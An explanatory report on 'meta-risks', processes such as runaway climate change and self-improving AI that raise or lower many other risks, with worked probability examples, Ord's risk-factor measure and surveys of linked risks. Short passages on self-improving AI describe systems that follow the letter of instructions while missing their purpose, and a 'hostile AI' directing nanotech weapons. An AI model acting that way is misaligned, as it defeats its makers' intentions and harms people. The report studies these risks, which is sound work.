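# Meta-risks: self-improving AI compared with climate change and other systemic risks

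## What a meta-risk is and the concepts behind it

A meta-risk is a risk that substantially raises or lowers the probability or severity of many other risks, so taking it into account means reassessing them. The two leading candidates are runaway climate change, in which warming causes further warming, and self-improving AI, which does the research that produces more capable AI.

A drought shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose the rains fail for two years in a poor border region. Few people die of hunger or thirst, because food aid arrives. But herders from both countries drive their cattle to the same few wells, and an old border quarrel becomes likely to lead to war. Families leave for camps, where hungry people live close together and drink dirty water, so an infection that would have died out among healthier people can become an epidemic. Counting only deaths from hunger and thirst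 would miss nearly all of the drought's effect, because it would leave out the greater risk of war and disease.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drought's direct risk, the harm it does by itself, is 1,000 deaths. In an ordinary year the region has a 2 percent chance of a war that would kill 200,000 people, which comes to 4,000 expected deaths (the toll times its probability). The drought raises the chance to 4 percent, adding another 4,000 expected deaths. An epidemic has a 10 percent chance in an ordinary year and would kill 20,000, for 2,000 expected deaths. The drought raises that chance to 15 percent and, because people are weaker, doubles the toll to 40,000, which brings the expected deaths to 6,000, or 4,000 more than before. Through its effect on these two other risks, the drought adds 8,000 expected deaths, eight times its direct risk.

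A single drought affects too few risks to count as a meta-risk, but the same reasoning applies to a global process that changes the odds of dozens of disasters at once.

### The vocabulary of risk

Before measuring a risk, disaster researchers divide it into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and assets more susceptible to harm, such as poverty or bad housing. In the border region, the drought is the hazard. The herders are exposed because they live there, and vulnerable because they have no savings and no other trade.

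A meta-risk can act on any of these. The drought left people malnourished and drove them to a place where the germ that caused the epidemic spreads easily. It did not affect the germ itself, so an analyst who watched only hazards would have seen no change.

Probability is how likely a harmful event is within some period, and severity is how much harm it does if it happens. Many analysts multiply the two and call the product "risk". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have calculated such expectation values since the 17th century, but this use of the word entered risk analysis only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. For meta-risks, it is useful to consider the two factors separately as well. A certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-thousand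 chance of losing a million have the same product, but few governments would prepare for them in the same way. A meta-risk may also change only one of the factors.

Global catastrophic risks, the risks of a worldwide disaster, are at the top of the scale of severity. Stauffer and colleagues use the common threshold of a tenth of the world's population dead, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. They admit that the figure is arbitrary. Some researchers would raise it to a quarter of the population and also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, all within a stated period. Critics of the 10 percent threshold object that it sets no period and that a death toll overlooks slower damage to societies and ecosystems, which can help bring about a catastrophe. The second objection has some merit here, since much of what a meta-risk does is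 slow damage of this kind. Stauffer and colleagues put the death toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 percent of humanity, so reaching the 10 percent threshold would take on the order of a hundred times as many deaths.

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it killed few people. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest that it might be best to treat extinction risk and existential risk separately, because the idea of lost potential depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable. Stauffer and colleagues instead define existential risk in terms of extinction or irreversible collapse, and include events that lead there "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" means that the definition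 also covers processes that would never destroy humanity by themselves but might cause something that would.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables the whole. The term comes from finance, and the economist William Cline used it in the title of a 1984 book on the Latin American debt crisis. Cline worried that the largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice the banks' own capital, so that a default by one or two big borrowers could bring down the lenders and then the lenders' lenders.

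Economists were slow to say exactly what the term meant. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), Gerald Dwyer remarked that it had grown up in policy discussions and that people often used it with no precise definition in mind. He compared several attempts. The Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had defined it in 2001 as the risk of an event that destroys value or confidence across much of the financial system and so probably damages the real economy. Dwyer objected that an earthquake or a coup would fit. He preferred a definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who spoke of the breakdown of an entire system as opposed to the breakdown of its parts. A practitioner, Darryll Hendricks, had borrowed from the natural sciences and described a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one, with self-reinforcing feedbacks that make the shift hard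 to reverse. Dwyer thought this a useful start for analysis but found no economic content in it. That lack of content is perhaps why the wording travels so well: with hardly a change it would describe the loss of an ice sheet. (Systematic risk, with which people sometimes confuse it, is something else, namely the part of an investment's risk that comes from movements of the whole market.)

After the 2008 financial crisis, the term "systemic risk" spread from finance to pandemics, war, cyberattacks and climate change, and the European Union's AI Act has since given it a separate legal meaning. A systemic risk is not necessarily a meta-risk. A panic that ruins every bank in a country is a systemic risk even if nothing outside finance changes, but it becomes a candidate for a meta-risk only if the resulting slump makes events such as wars, famines and coups more likely.

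Disasters can also coincide without a meta-risk. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a guide from a group that works on feeding people through catastrophes, describes how COVID-19 reached parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia during one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Lockdowns and locusts together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone. This is a compound risk, in which two disasters hit the same place at the same time, and neither needs to have changed the odds of many others.

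### A term without a settled meaning

"Meta-risk" is not an established term, and at least three other ideas go by the same or a similar name.

One of them concerns root causes. A forum post on "meta existential risk" attributes existential risks to exponential growth combined with failures of coordination. For example, rivals race to build a powerful technology because whoever slows down for safety loses, and countries keep polluting because restraint by one country alone achieves little. On this view, climate change and AI are products of the meta-risk, whereas this report calls them meta-risks themselves because of their effects on other risks. Poor coordination fits both definitions, since it gives rise to dangerous technologies and also makes pandemics and wars worse.

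Writers on finance have used "meta-risk" to mean the hubris of a firm that believes it has measured and controlled everything, and more generally the risk that a risk assessment is itself wrong. The Oxford Martin School's *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015) gives an example from insurance. Underwriters estimate risks with statistical models and then apply their own judgement to set a price. They are supposed to allow for the models' imperfections, but people tend to be swayed by a model once they have seen its output. An error of this sort changes what people believe about a flood or a storm, but not the flood or storm itself. It can add to the harm only when people act on the belief, as when an insurer with a bad model sells more cover than it can pay out.

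Regulators use the term in a more technical sense that does not involve catastrophe. *Meta risk management and tax system integrity*, by Braithwaite and Williams, defines meta risk management as "the risk management of risk management" and studies how the Australian Taxation Office was building up its capacity for it. An agency of this kind has methods for finding and handling risks, and somebody has to manage the risk that those methods fail.

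### Threat multipliers and risk factors

The phrase "threat multiplier", from American defence circles, is closer to the sense used here. In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, a research organisation, brought together 11 retired generals and admirals, who spent eight months studying what climate change meant for national security. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, they found that climate change acts as a threat multiplier for instability in some of the world's most volatile regions and will add to tensions even in stable ones. Sherri Goodman, who led the board, was looking for a way to express this in early 2007. In an interview at the Wilson Center, she agreed that the phrase had come to her as a play on "force multiplier", the military's term for anything that makes the same troops more effective.

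Climate change is called a "threat multiplier" because its effects interact with existing threats and sources of instability and can make them worse, as Goodman and Baudu (2023) explain in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*. Goodman is writing the history of a phrase she coined herself, but it did catch on, first in the American military and then among policymakers and scholars abroad. It appealed to officers because it let them treat climate change as part of their job without claiming that warming causes wars.

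Taken literally, though, a multiplier is too narrow for a meta-risk, because it can only scale dangers that already exist and cannot create new ones. The phrase also implies that risks only increase, while a meta-risk may lower some. An AI system that helps researchers design vaccines faster would reduce the severity of a pandemic, but the same system might make it easier to engineer the pathogen. Stauffer and colleagues used wider wording that very nearly defines a meta-risk, though they did not use the term. After surveying experts on a UN list of hazards, they set climate change and artificial intelligence apart from the list as processes that could "create, modify or amplify" other hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities.

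The other closely related concept is the philosopher Toby Ord's "existential risk factor", which is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. Something that made regional famines, bank failures and civil wars much more common would be a meta-risk, but it would be an existential risk factor only if some of that trouble also threatened humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Something that raised the danger of a single kind of extinction-level war and affected nothing else would be an existential risk factor but not a meta-risk. People use these terms loosely. ALLFED, for example, treats "risk factor" and "threat multiplier" as the same thing and gives climate change and AI as its two examples.

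### From X factors to a "superset worry"

Runaway climate change was one of five "X factors" in a list of global risks that the World Economic Forum and the journal *Nature* published in 2013. In the World Economic Forum's *X Factors*, *Nature* editor Tim Appenzeller described them as dangers that could develop largely unnoticed, many of them unexpected consequences of scientific and technological ambition. *Nature*'s editors and journalists pooled their expertise to pick the most plausible, and Appenzeller called the result part science and part speculation. Scientific American's *Davos* (2013) reports that the topics at that year's Davos session also included the costs of ageing populations, rogue attempts to engineer the climate, and the enhancement of human thinking. The editors chose dangers for their surprise rather than for how many other dangers they would alter, so the list is at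 best a forerunner of the idea of a meta-risk.

Warming was put on the list because of feedback, a loop in which the effect of a process acts back on its cause. The World Economic Forum's *Has climate change tipped out of control?* (2013) explains the best-known case. Snow and sea ice reflect sunlight. When they melt, the darker land and water beneath absorb more heat, and the extra heat melts more ice. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) adds thawing permafrost and dying forests to the loops that can speed up warming.

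A loop of this kind can level off. If every degree of warming caused another half degree, the additions would shrink (a half, a quarter, an eighth) and an initial degree would lead to a total of two. If every degree caused another full degree or more, the total would keep rising. A runaway process has feedback strong enough to keep it going, or accelerating, without further push from outside. A tipping point, by contrast, is a threshold beyond which part of a system moves to a new state and does not readily return. The World Economic Forum gives the example of the ice on Greenland and Antarctica, which is kilometres thick. Once it had gone, new ice would have to form at lower elevations, where the air is warmer, so cooling the planet again might not bring it back.

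Self-improving AI has a similar loop. AI systems help design more capable successors, which then do the next round of research better. This does not require any single program to rewrite itself. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which growth in capability becomes rapid and sustains itself. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Whether research speeds up in this way, or each further advance gets harder to find, is in dispute.

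Self-improving AI can be called a meta-risk because more capable AI affects so many other dangers, including the faults of AI itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that fast self-improvement would compound every existing problem in keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions. It considers the case of a system that already follows the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose, and that can also improve itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. One AI researcher called self-improving AI "kind of like a superset worry relative to all the other ones". The interviewers grouped that remark with similar ones from most of the 25 under the heading "meta risk concern".

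## Testing whether a risk is a meta-risk

To decide whether some risk R is a meta-risk, an analyst draws up a list of other risks and asks five questions about them.

- How many of them would change if R happened?
- By how much would each one change?
- In which direction?
- By what mechanism?
- Would the change alter anyone's priorities?

The definition sets no threshold for "many" or "substantially", so borderline cases depend on whether R's effects would change priorities. Most ministries would have reason to move money if R doubled the likelihood of three of the largest risks, but none would if R made 20 small risks 1 percent more likely than before.

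### Comparing the world with R and without it

For each other risk X, the test compares P(X given R), the chance of X if R happens, with P(X given not R), the chance of X if R does not happen, over the same period. In the drought example, the chance of war was 4 percent with the drought and 2 percent without it, so the ratio is two and the difference is two percentage points. Both figures are useful because a large ratio can come with a small difference. Few people need to change their plans if a risk rises tenfold from one in a million to one in 100,000, which adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Raising a 10 percent risk by a tenth adds one percentage point.

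These probabilities leave out severity. The drought also doubled the death toll of an epidemic. To capture that, the analyst has to compare expected deaths or treat severe and mild epidemics as separate events.

"Not R" needs as careful a description as R. Warming is a matter of degree, so the estimated effect of climate change on famine depends on whether the analyst compares 3 degrees of warming with 1.5 degrees or with none. For self-improving AI, the natural comparison is with AI that only people improve. Comparing it with a world without AI would wrongly attribute the effects of every AI system already in use to self-improvement.

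Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world faces three independent risks with chances of 2, 3 and 5 percent a century. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 90.3 percent, so the chance that at least one happens is 9.7 percent. Add a risk R that has a 30 percent chance of happening, does no direct harm, and doubles each of the others if it happens. With R, their chances are 4, 6 and 10 percent, and the chance of at least one is 18.8 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether R will happen, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

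0.7 × 9.7% + 0.3 × 18.8% = 12.4%

R therefore adds 2.7 points, which is more than the smallest risk's total. R would come last in a ranking by direct harm, because its direct harm is zero.

The analyst should also check R's effect on each risk before adding the risks up, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose that R doubles the 2 percent risk, halves the 5 percent risk and leaves the other unchanged. If R happens, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.2 percent, a little lower than before, and anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that R hardly matters. But the first risk, now 4 percent, is larger than the second, now 2.5 percent, so an official who had divided a budget between them would have to divide it again.

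### Ord's measure of a risk factor

The best-known measure of this sort is Toby Ord's measure of existential risk factors, from the sixth chapter of *The Precipice* (2020). In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that one imagines removing the factor and asks how far the total existential risk over the coming century would fall. He guessed that removing war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth. The opposite of a risk factor is an "existential security factor", which lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe (EA Forum, *Existential risk factor*).

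If R either happens or does not, and E stands for an existential catastrophe, the fall is P(E) − P(E given not R), provided that R causes the difference. P(E) is itself an average over the worlds with R and the worlds without it, so the same quantity can be written as:

P(R) × [P(E given R) − P(E given not R)]

If E is "at least one of the three disasters", the numbers above give 0.3 × (18.8 − 9.7), or 2.7 points, as before. This form of the formula separates how likely R is from how much difference it would make, and people may disagree about either.

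Ord liked the measure because it allows an "apples to apples" comparison between a risk factor and a direct risk. He had noticed that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire anyone who works on asteroids, but see someone who tries to ease tensions between China and America as not quite part of their group. Yet he put the risk from asteroids far below 1 percent a century.

A risk factor's share should not be added to the shares of the direct risks, however. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares great-power conflict with tobacco, which leads to death in many ways, including lung cancer. A health ministry can sort the same deaths by disease or by what caused the disease, but adding the two lists together would be a mistake. Ord likewise noted that an existential risk factor is another way of dividing the same total, so the shares need not add up to 100 percent.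 In the worked example, removing R would lower the total by 2.7 points, while removing each of the three disasters instead, one at a time, would lower it by 2.3, 3.5 and 6.0 points. These four figures add up to about 14.6 points, more than the total of 12.4, because each assumes that everything else is still in place.

Ord roughly guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percent of existential risk over the century as a risk factor, compared with about one in 1,000 as a direct risk. He was doubtful about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together cause an existential catastrophe that neither could cause alone. If two disasters are independent and each has a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. He also considered a case in which one disaster makes another more likely. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would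 make some other danger ten times as likely. If that danger is extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord put at about one in 10,000 a century, extreme climate change would add less than one in 20,000 to the risk.

A small proportional increase in a large risk can add much more. Ord suggested that even a moderate amount of climate change might strain governments and international bodies enough to raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. He put AI at 10 percent and engineered pandemics at one in 30, so the increase would be about 1.3 percentage points, slightly above the top of the range he had just given. He called the estimate a sketch and said that nobody had really challenged him on it. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than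 he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

Ord's scepticism about double catastrophes is reasonable, but the one-in-10,000 figure depends on independence. Multiplying one in a hundred by one in a hundred assumes that P(X given R) equals P(X given not R), which is what the test is supposed to find out. Ord accepted that a correlation between the two disasters would change the answer, but he had trouble finding one that was strong enough.

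### How one process weakens many defences

A single process could make epidemics, wars and industrial accidents all more dangerous, because people rely on the same set of defences against all three. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild, so that it does not end in extinction.

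A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore write its probability p as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

For an engineered virus, made-up values of 20 percent for c, 10 percent for g and 5 percent for e give a 0.1 percent probability of extinction. If some process R makes each layer 1.5 times as likely to fail, the values rise to 30, 15 and 7.5 percent, and the probability of extinction rises to 0.34 percent, about 3.4 times as much (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375). People who monitored only laboratories, only hospitals or only food stores would each see things get somewhat worse, but none of them would see the total risk triple.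 The total doubles if each layer becomes 26 percent more likely to fail.

The changes can also offset each other. An AI system that makes pathogens easier to engineer raises c, while one that speeds up vaccine design lowers g. If c doubles and g halves, p stays the same, but laboratories need tighter security than before.

R can do all this without affecting the virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which may never grow into a global catastrophe but can hinder the cooperation that many defences require. Resilience may also weaken gradually, without any newsworthy event, as economies become more specialised and interdependent.

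For a disaster that grows step by step, like an epidemic, the paper lists some ways the response can fail. Countries may not trust each other enough to act together, or they may not recognize the danger until late, as with a disease that has a long incubation period. The disaster may also spread too fast for anyone to react. An analyst looking for a mechanism can start by asking whether R makes any of these failures more likely.

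The paper's historical example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the crowding prevented aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, the ordinary precaution against such a collision. The attack damaged neither plane, so an investigator who looked only at its direct damage would have had no reason to mention Tenerife.

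The figure of 3.4 illustrates how modest changes compound, but a real process need not multiply the risk by that amount. A layer that already fails nearly every time cannot become 1.5 times as likely to fail. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be global, so R can only worsen the other two layers and multiply the risk by at most 2.25. Multiplying the probabilities also ignores interactions between layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow work on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable, but they might also hinder terrorists.

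### How the test goes wrong

The most common error is to conclude that one risk raises another when a third factor raises both. Suppose that half the world's countries have weak governments, and that in any decade these countries have a 40 percent chance of a banking crisis and a 20 percent chance of a coup. In the other countries, the chances are 10 percent and 2 percent. Suppose also that banking crises have no effect on coups. In the pooled data for all countries, coups would still occur in 16 percent of the decades with a banking crisis and only 9 percent of those without. Banking crises would seem to make coups nearly twice as likely, but preventing the crises would not reduce the number of coups.

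The conditional probabilities are correct, but they come from sorting countries into groups, while Ord's button removes R and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. The analyst can better approximate the button by comparing countries with similar governments. Among weak governments, the chance of a coup is 20 percent with or without a crisis, so the supposed effect disappears.

Self-improving AI could produce the same illusion. If rivalry between states both speeds up AI research and makes war more likely, then worlds with self-improving AI will have more wars than worlds without it, even if the AI starts none of them. We also can't compare past centuries with and without self-improving AI, because none had it. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* includes how to estimate a causal effect when there is little or no precedent, and how to allow for correlations between risks and between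 risk factors. Where records are missing, the case for a meta-risk rests largely on the mechanism, and each step of that mechanism needs its own evidence.

Double counting is easier to spot. In the drought example, the war killed 200,000 people and the epidemic killed 40,000. If the 200,000 included refugees who died of disease in the camps, some of them would also be counted in the 40,000, and the drought's indirect toll would be too high.

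The same thing happens when someone lists a meta-risk next to the risks it works through. In the worked example, the 30 percent chance of R raises the probabilities of the three disasters from 2, 3 and 5 percent to 2.6, 3.9 and 6.5 percent. Those figures already include R's contribution, so a table that also listed R separately, at 2.7 percent, would count it twice. Harm can also be double-counted when two risk factors overlap. If warming ruins harvests and hunger then leads to war, an analyst might attribute the whole war to climate change and again to famine. Ord noted that once someone has eliminated one factor, eliminating an overlapping one will reduce risk by less than estimated for that factor alone.

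### The objection that anything can be a risk factor

If everyone stopped neglecting existential risk, governments would fund the right research, companies would take fewer chances, and much of the danger might go away. By Ord's measure, then, neglect is an enormous risk factor, perhaps bigger than AI, pandemics and nuclear war combined. "Bad decisions" and "human short-sightedness" would also score very high. A test that rates all of these so highly cannot be much help in choosing what to work on.

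Ord anticipated this problem and called his own idea "dangerous". He said that better education might well reduce existential risk, but he feared that people who cared about existential risk would drift into general good causes, where one more person makes little difference because many others already support them. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, thought that motivated reasoning might also contribute, since people could find a connection between existential risk and whatever they already wanted to do, and Ord agreed. He also worried that people without the concept would make the opposite mistake of focusing only on a few direct risks and ignoring what contributes to them.

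A candidate meta-risk should be a specific process that someone can act on. We should be able to describe the process without mentioning the harms it is supposed to cause, explain what less of it would look like, and name people who could reduce it. "Neglect of existential risk" fails because it means doing too little about existential risks, so we learn nothing by finding that it raises them. Climate change passes because we can describe it as greenhouse gases trapping heat, less of it would mean lower concentrations of those gases, and the people who burn and regulate fuel can act. Self-improving AI also passes, since developers could hand over less of their research to AI systems or supervise it more closely, and governments could make them do so.

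Whether R raises other risks is a fact about the world, even if nobody can do anything about it. The requirement that people be able to act on R is a practical one, because a condition that nobody can change belongs in the background of every estimate and gives no reason to prefer one course of action to another. Acting on R can mean weakening its link to other risks as well as preventing it. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, but people can store food, which would weaken the link between the eruption and famine.

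The requirement to be specific can also be taken too far. "Bad global governance", which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give as an example of a risk factor, is too vague to act on. One could narrow it to the weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's in 2020. This factor is specific enough to act on, but better funding for the convention would mainly reduce one group of risks, so its weakness is not a meta-risk. Something in between, such as the breakdown of cooperation between particular powers, is a better candidate. Even a good candidate is not necessarily the best place to spend effort. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it does more good to reduce specific risks, clusters of risks or the factors underneath them.

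### Running away is a separate property

The five questions do not cover whether R can run away, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for R to be a meta-risk. A rumour can start a run on a small bank that feeds on itself until the vault is empty, with no consequences outside the town. A huge volcanic eruption is over fairly soon and does not cause the next one, but if its dust spoiled harvests around the world, it could make famine, epidemics and unrest more likely. Ord thought it very unlikely that warming could run away until the oceans boiled off, as on Venus, but he still counted climate change as a risk factor because even ordinary warming puts strain on governments.

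Running away matters because it makes a meta-risk harder to stop. While a process still depends on an outside push, people who see it making wars or epidemics more common can reduce the push, and at least some of the added risk should go away. Once the process sustains itself, reducing the push may no longer work, so people have to act earlier, on a forecast, before most of the damage has appeared. Suppose R begins at the start of the century in the worked example. It adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of disaster if people cannot stop it, but about 1.4 if they stop it after 50 years and the three risks then return to their old levels.

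## Screening war, financial crises, pandemics and weak governance

Two groups of researchers have each screened a list of risks for those that spread from one field to others. One surveyed disaster experts about 302 hazards, and the other mapped the links between twelve global risks.

### The UN survey of 302 hazards

Stauffer and colleagues began with a UN catalogue of 302 hazards. Of these, 88 are biological, 60 involve weather or water, and only eight are societal, a category that includes armed conflict and economic shocks. In a survey, they asked specialists in groups linked to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and how. They used 254 of the responses.

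They then ranked the hazards by how far the experts agreed. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, for a score of 100 percent. On flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not, for a score of 49 percent. Stauffer and colleagues dropped every hazard with fewer than five answers and picked the ten with the highest scores:

- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage that conflict causes
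- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, and radiation
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- volcanic gases and aerosols
- disruption of infrastructure, and hazards from internet-connected devices

A high score shows that the experts agreed, not that the hazard is especially dangerous. Toxic algae can poison seafood and kill farmed fish, but they seem unlikely to threaten humanity the way nuclear war does. A hazard can also score high by chance if few experts rate it. If experts were evenly split over a hazard and only five answered, all five would say yes one time in 32, so a few of the 302 hazards could reach the top by luck. The experts also judged whether a hazard could grow, not whether it changes the odds of other disasters. Antimicrobial resistance makes infections harder to treat and outbreaks harder to stop, but it has little effect on wars or bank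 failures.

Stauffer and colleagues added climate change and AI after respondents pointed out that the catalogue had no proper entry for either. They added both as processes that act on other hazards, with support from the research literature. There is no count of experts for and against, as there is for war or flash floods. The researchers suggest that the catalogue left the two out because each groups many hazards together or is still emerging. They also noticed that experts disagreed a good deal about environmental hazards, perhaps because climate change worsens most of them at once and no single one stands out.

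The survey is weak evidence that climate change and AI are the two largest meta-risks, because nobody scored them against the other candidates. It does show how a catalogue can miss a meta-risk. A catalogue that lists every flood, germ and explosion separately has no obvious place for a process that makes 50 of them more likely.

Stauffer and colleagues then listed ten characteristics that dangers of this kind share. Some describe how the harm grows: it increases exponentially, reaches the whole world, cascades from one sector to the next and changes societies irreversibly. Others describe why people struggle to respond: the danger exceeds their capacity to cope, erodes trust and cooperation, is uncertain and complex, and requires governments to share responsibility. The last two are that many of these dangers come from technology and many are new. Not every hazard has all ten, since a volcano,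 for example, has no technological origin, and the briefing illustrates most of them with a single example. The loss of coping capacity and the loss of trust are probably the most useful for finding meta-risks, because people rely on coping capacity and trust in almost every kind of disaster.

### The map of twelve risks

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) examines more directly how risks affect each other. Its list includes nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes, AI, "global system collapse" (an economic or social collapse worldwide) and "future bad global governance". A map uses arrows to show where one risk makes another worse and where solving one would help with another.

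On the map of twelve risks, bad governance and system collapse are each linked to all the others in both directions. Bad governance can worsen each of the other eleven risks, and each of them can worsen governance. Every risk also strains the global system, and a collapsed system would be more vulnerable to every risk. These links alone make up 42 of the 132 possible one-way links.

The other links are more specific. Nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes would all change the climate, which would harm ecosystems. AI could design and direct tiny weapons built with nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would give a hostile AI more tools. Remedies also have side effects. For example, more nuclear power could reduce carbon emissions but might help more countries get nuclear weapons.

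Pamlin and Armstrong called their map an initial overview. They built it from studies of individual links because they found no earlier work on how all twelve risks relate to one another. The arrows show direction but not strength, so a link that doubles a risk looks the same as one that raises it by 1%.

Bad governance is also central partly because its definition includes "failing to solve major solvable problems". If governments let an avoidable pandemic spread, that counts as bad governance, so bad governance worsens pandemics by definition. "Neglect of existential risk" has the same flaw.

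### What people think is linked

Two large surveys now measure which risks people think lead to others. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 934 people answered the question about links between risks in August and September 2025. For each of ten risks drawn at random from a list of 33, they could name up to five others it would probably trigger. Inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn.

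The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks. Respondents saw geopolitical tensions as the most connected risk, with a connection strength of 155, followed by failure to act on climate change with 143. A global financial crisis scored 77. The strongest single link was between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war. The data are from 2024, but the UN released the report in July 2025. According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, the Secretary-General has promised a second edition by December 2026.

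The two surveys disagree about the most connected risk partly because they offered different lists to different people. Neither used a random sample. The Forum draws on its own network of experts and decision-makers, and the UN asked people in government, business, universities and civil society. Other groups give different answers. *What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence considers competition between global powers the most influential trend and AI the most uncertain one. The wording also matters. A link between geopolitical tensions and war is almost true by definition, because big wars seldom begin between countries on good terms.

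The Forum's method also makes it hard to pick out a meta-risk. A risk's influence is a count of its links in both directions, so inequality may score highly because people see it as a result of many other problems. Each respondent could link a risk to at most five others that it would trigger, even if it raised 20. Respondents who thought AI would make pandemics less deadly could not record this, because the question was only about risks that others would trigger. The published map leaves out links that fewer than 25 percent of respondents named, so a link between two diseases that only epidemiologists know about would probably be missing.

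Opinions also change faster than many of the risks. In the World Economic Forum's two-year outlook, "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes tariffs and sanctions, rose eight places in a year to first. "Critical change to Earth systems" fell seven places to 24th, though it was still third in the ten-year outlook. It fell because respondents had more urgent concerns, not because the climate had become safer.

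Respondents to the UN survey may underrate the collapse of multilateral institutions. They ranked it 27th out of 28 risks in importance, a score that combines likelihood and severity, but Pamlin and Armstrong put bad governance at the centre of their map. Both views could be correct, because a score based on the severity of the collapse itself can easily leave out its effect on epidemics and wars.

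A link that hundreds of people name in a survey is still a hypothesis until someone tests it. Such surveys are useful, though, because they show which links deserve a closer look and because, as the United Nations points out, perceptions influence which policies get support.

### An asteroid impact

Five cases show how the test works. In each, it matters how long the effect lasts. Suppose an event doubles the annual chance of war from 1 to 2 percent. If the effect lasts three years, it adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of war over that period. If it lasts 50 years, it adds about 24.

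An asteroid impact is the simplest case. Pamlin and Armstrong estimate that an asteroid at least 5 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 20 million years, or a roughly 1 in 200,000 chance per century. An impact on land would destroy an area the size of Holland, but most of the damage would come from dust thrown high into the atmosphere, which would cool the climate, reduce harvests and cause political instability. Stauffer and colleagues think very large volcanic eruptions could affect the climate for a decade or more, which suggests that the worst effects of an impact might fade within decades.

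An impact would therefore make famine and war much more likely. It is still mainly a direct risk, because the famine would follow so closely from the dust that it counts as part of the asteroid's death toll. An impact is also so improbable that, even if it made some other disaster certain, it could add at most 0.0005 percentage points to that disaster's probability over a century, too little to change priorities. For nuclear war, Pamlin and Armstrong cite estimates of around 10 percent over the next century or so. If such a war doubled the chance of another disaster from 5 to 10 percent, the risk of war would add half a percentage point to that disaster's overall probability, a thousand times as much as the asteroid could.

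Other risks can, however, change how many people an asteroid strike kills. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that early work on global catastrophes often treated the hazard as the whole risk and neglected how well the world would cope. The same asteroid would kill many more people if the world were at war and its food stores were empty. Preparation would make no difference for only a few hazards, such as a hypothetical collapse of the vacuum of space, which would destroy everything.

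### The 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 crisis is a standard example of systemic risk. Losses on American mortgages made banks afraid to lend to each other, and the failure of one of them, Lehman Brothers, nearly brought down the rest. Stauffer and colleagues partly blame rigid government, because American regulators could see trouble in the housing market but largely kept to their existing policies.

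The damage spread beyond finance. Unemployment in the United States doubled from 5 to 10 percent by October 2009 and took until 2015 to come back down. Greece could no longer pay its debts, and its last bailout ended only in 2018. In 2011, while the Greek government was cutting its health budget, HIV infections among people who inject drugs rose sharply in Athens.

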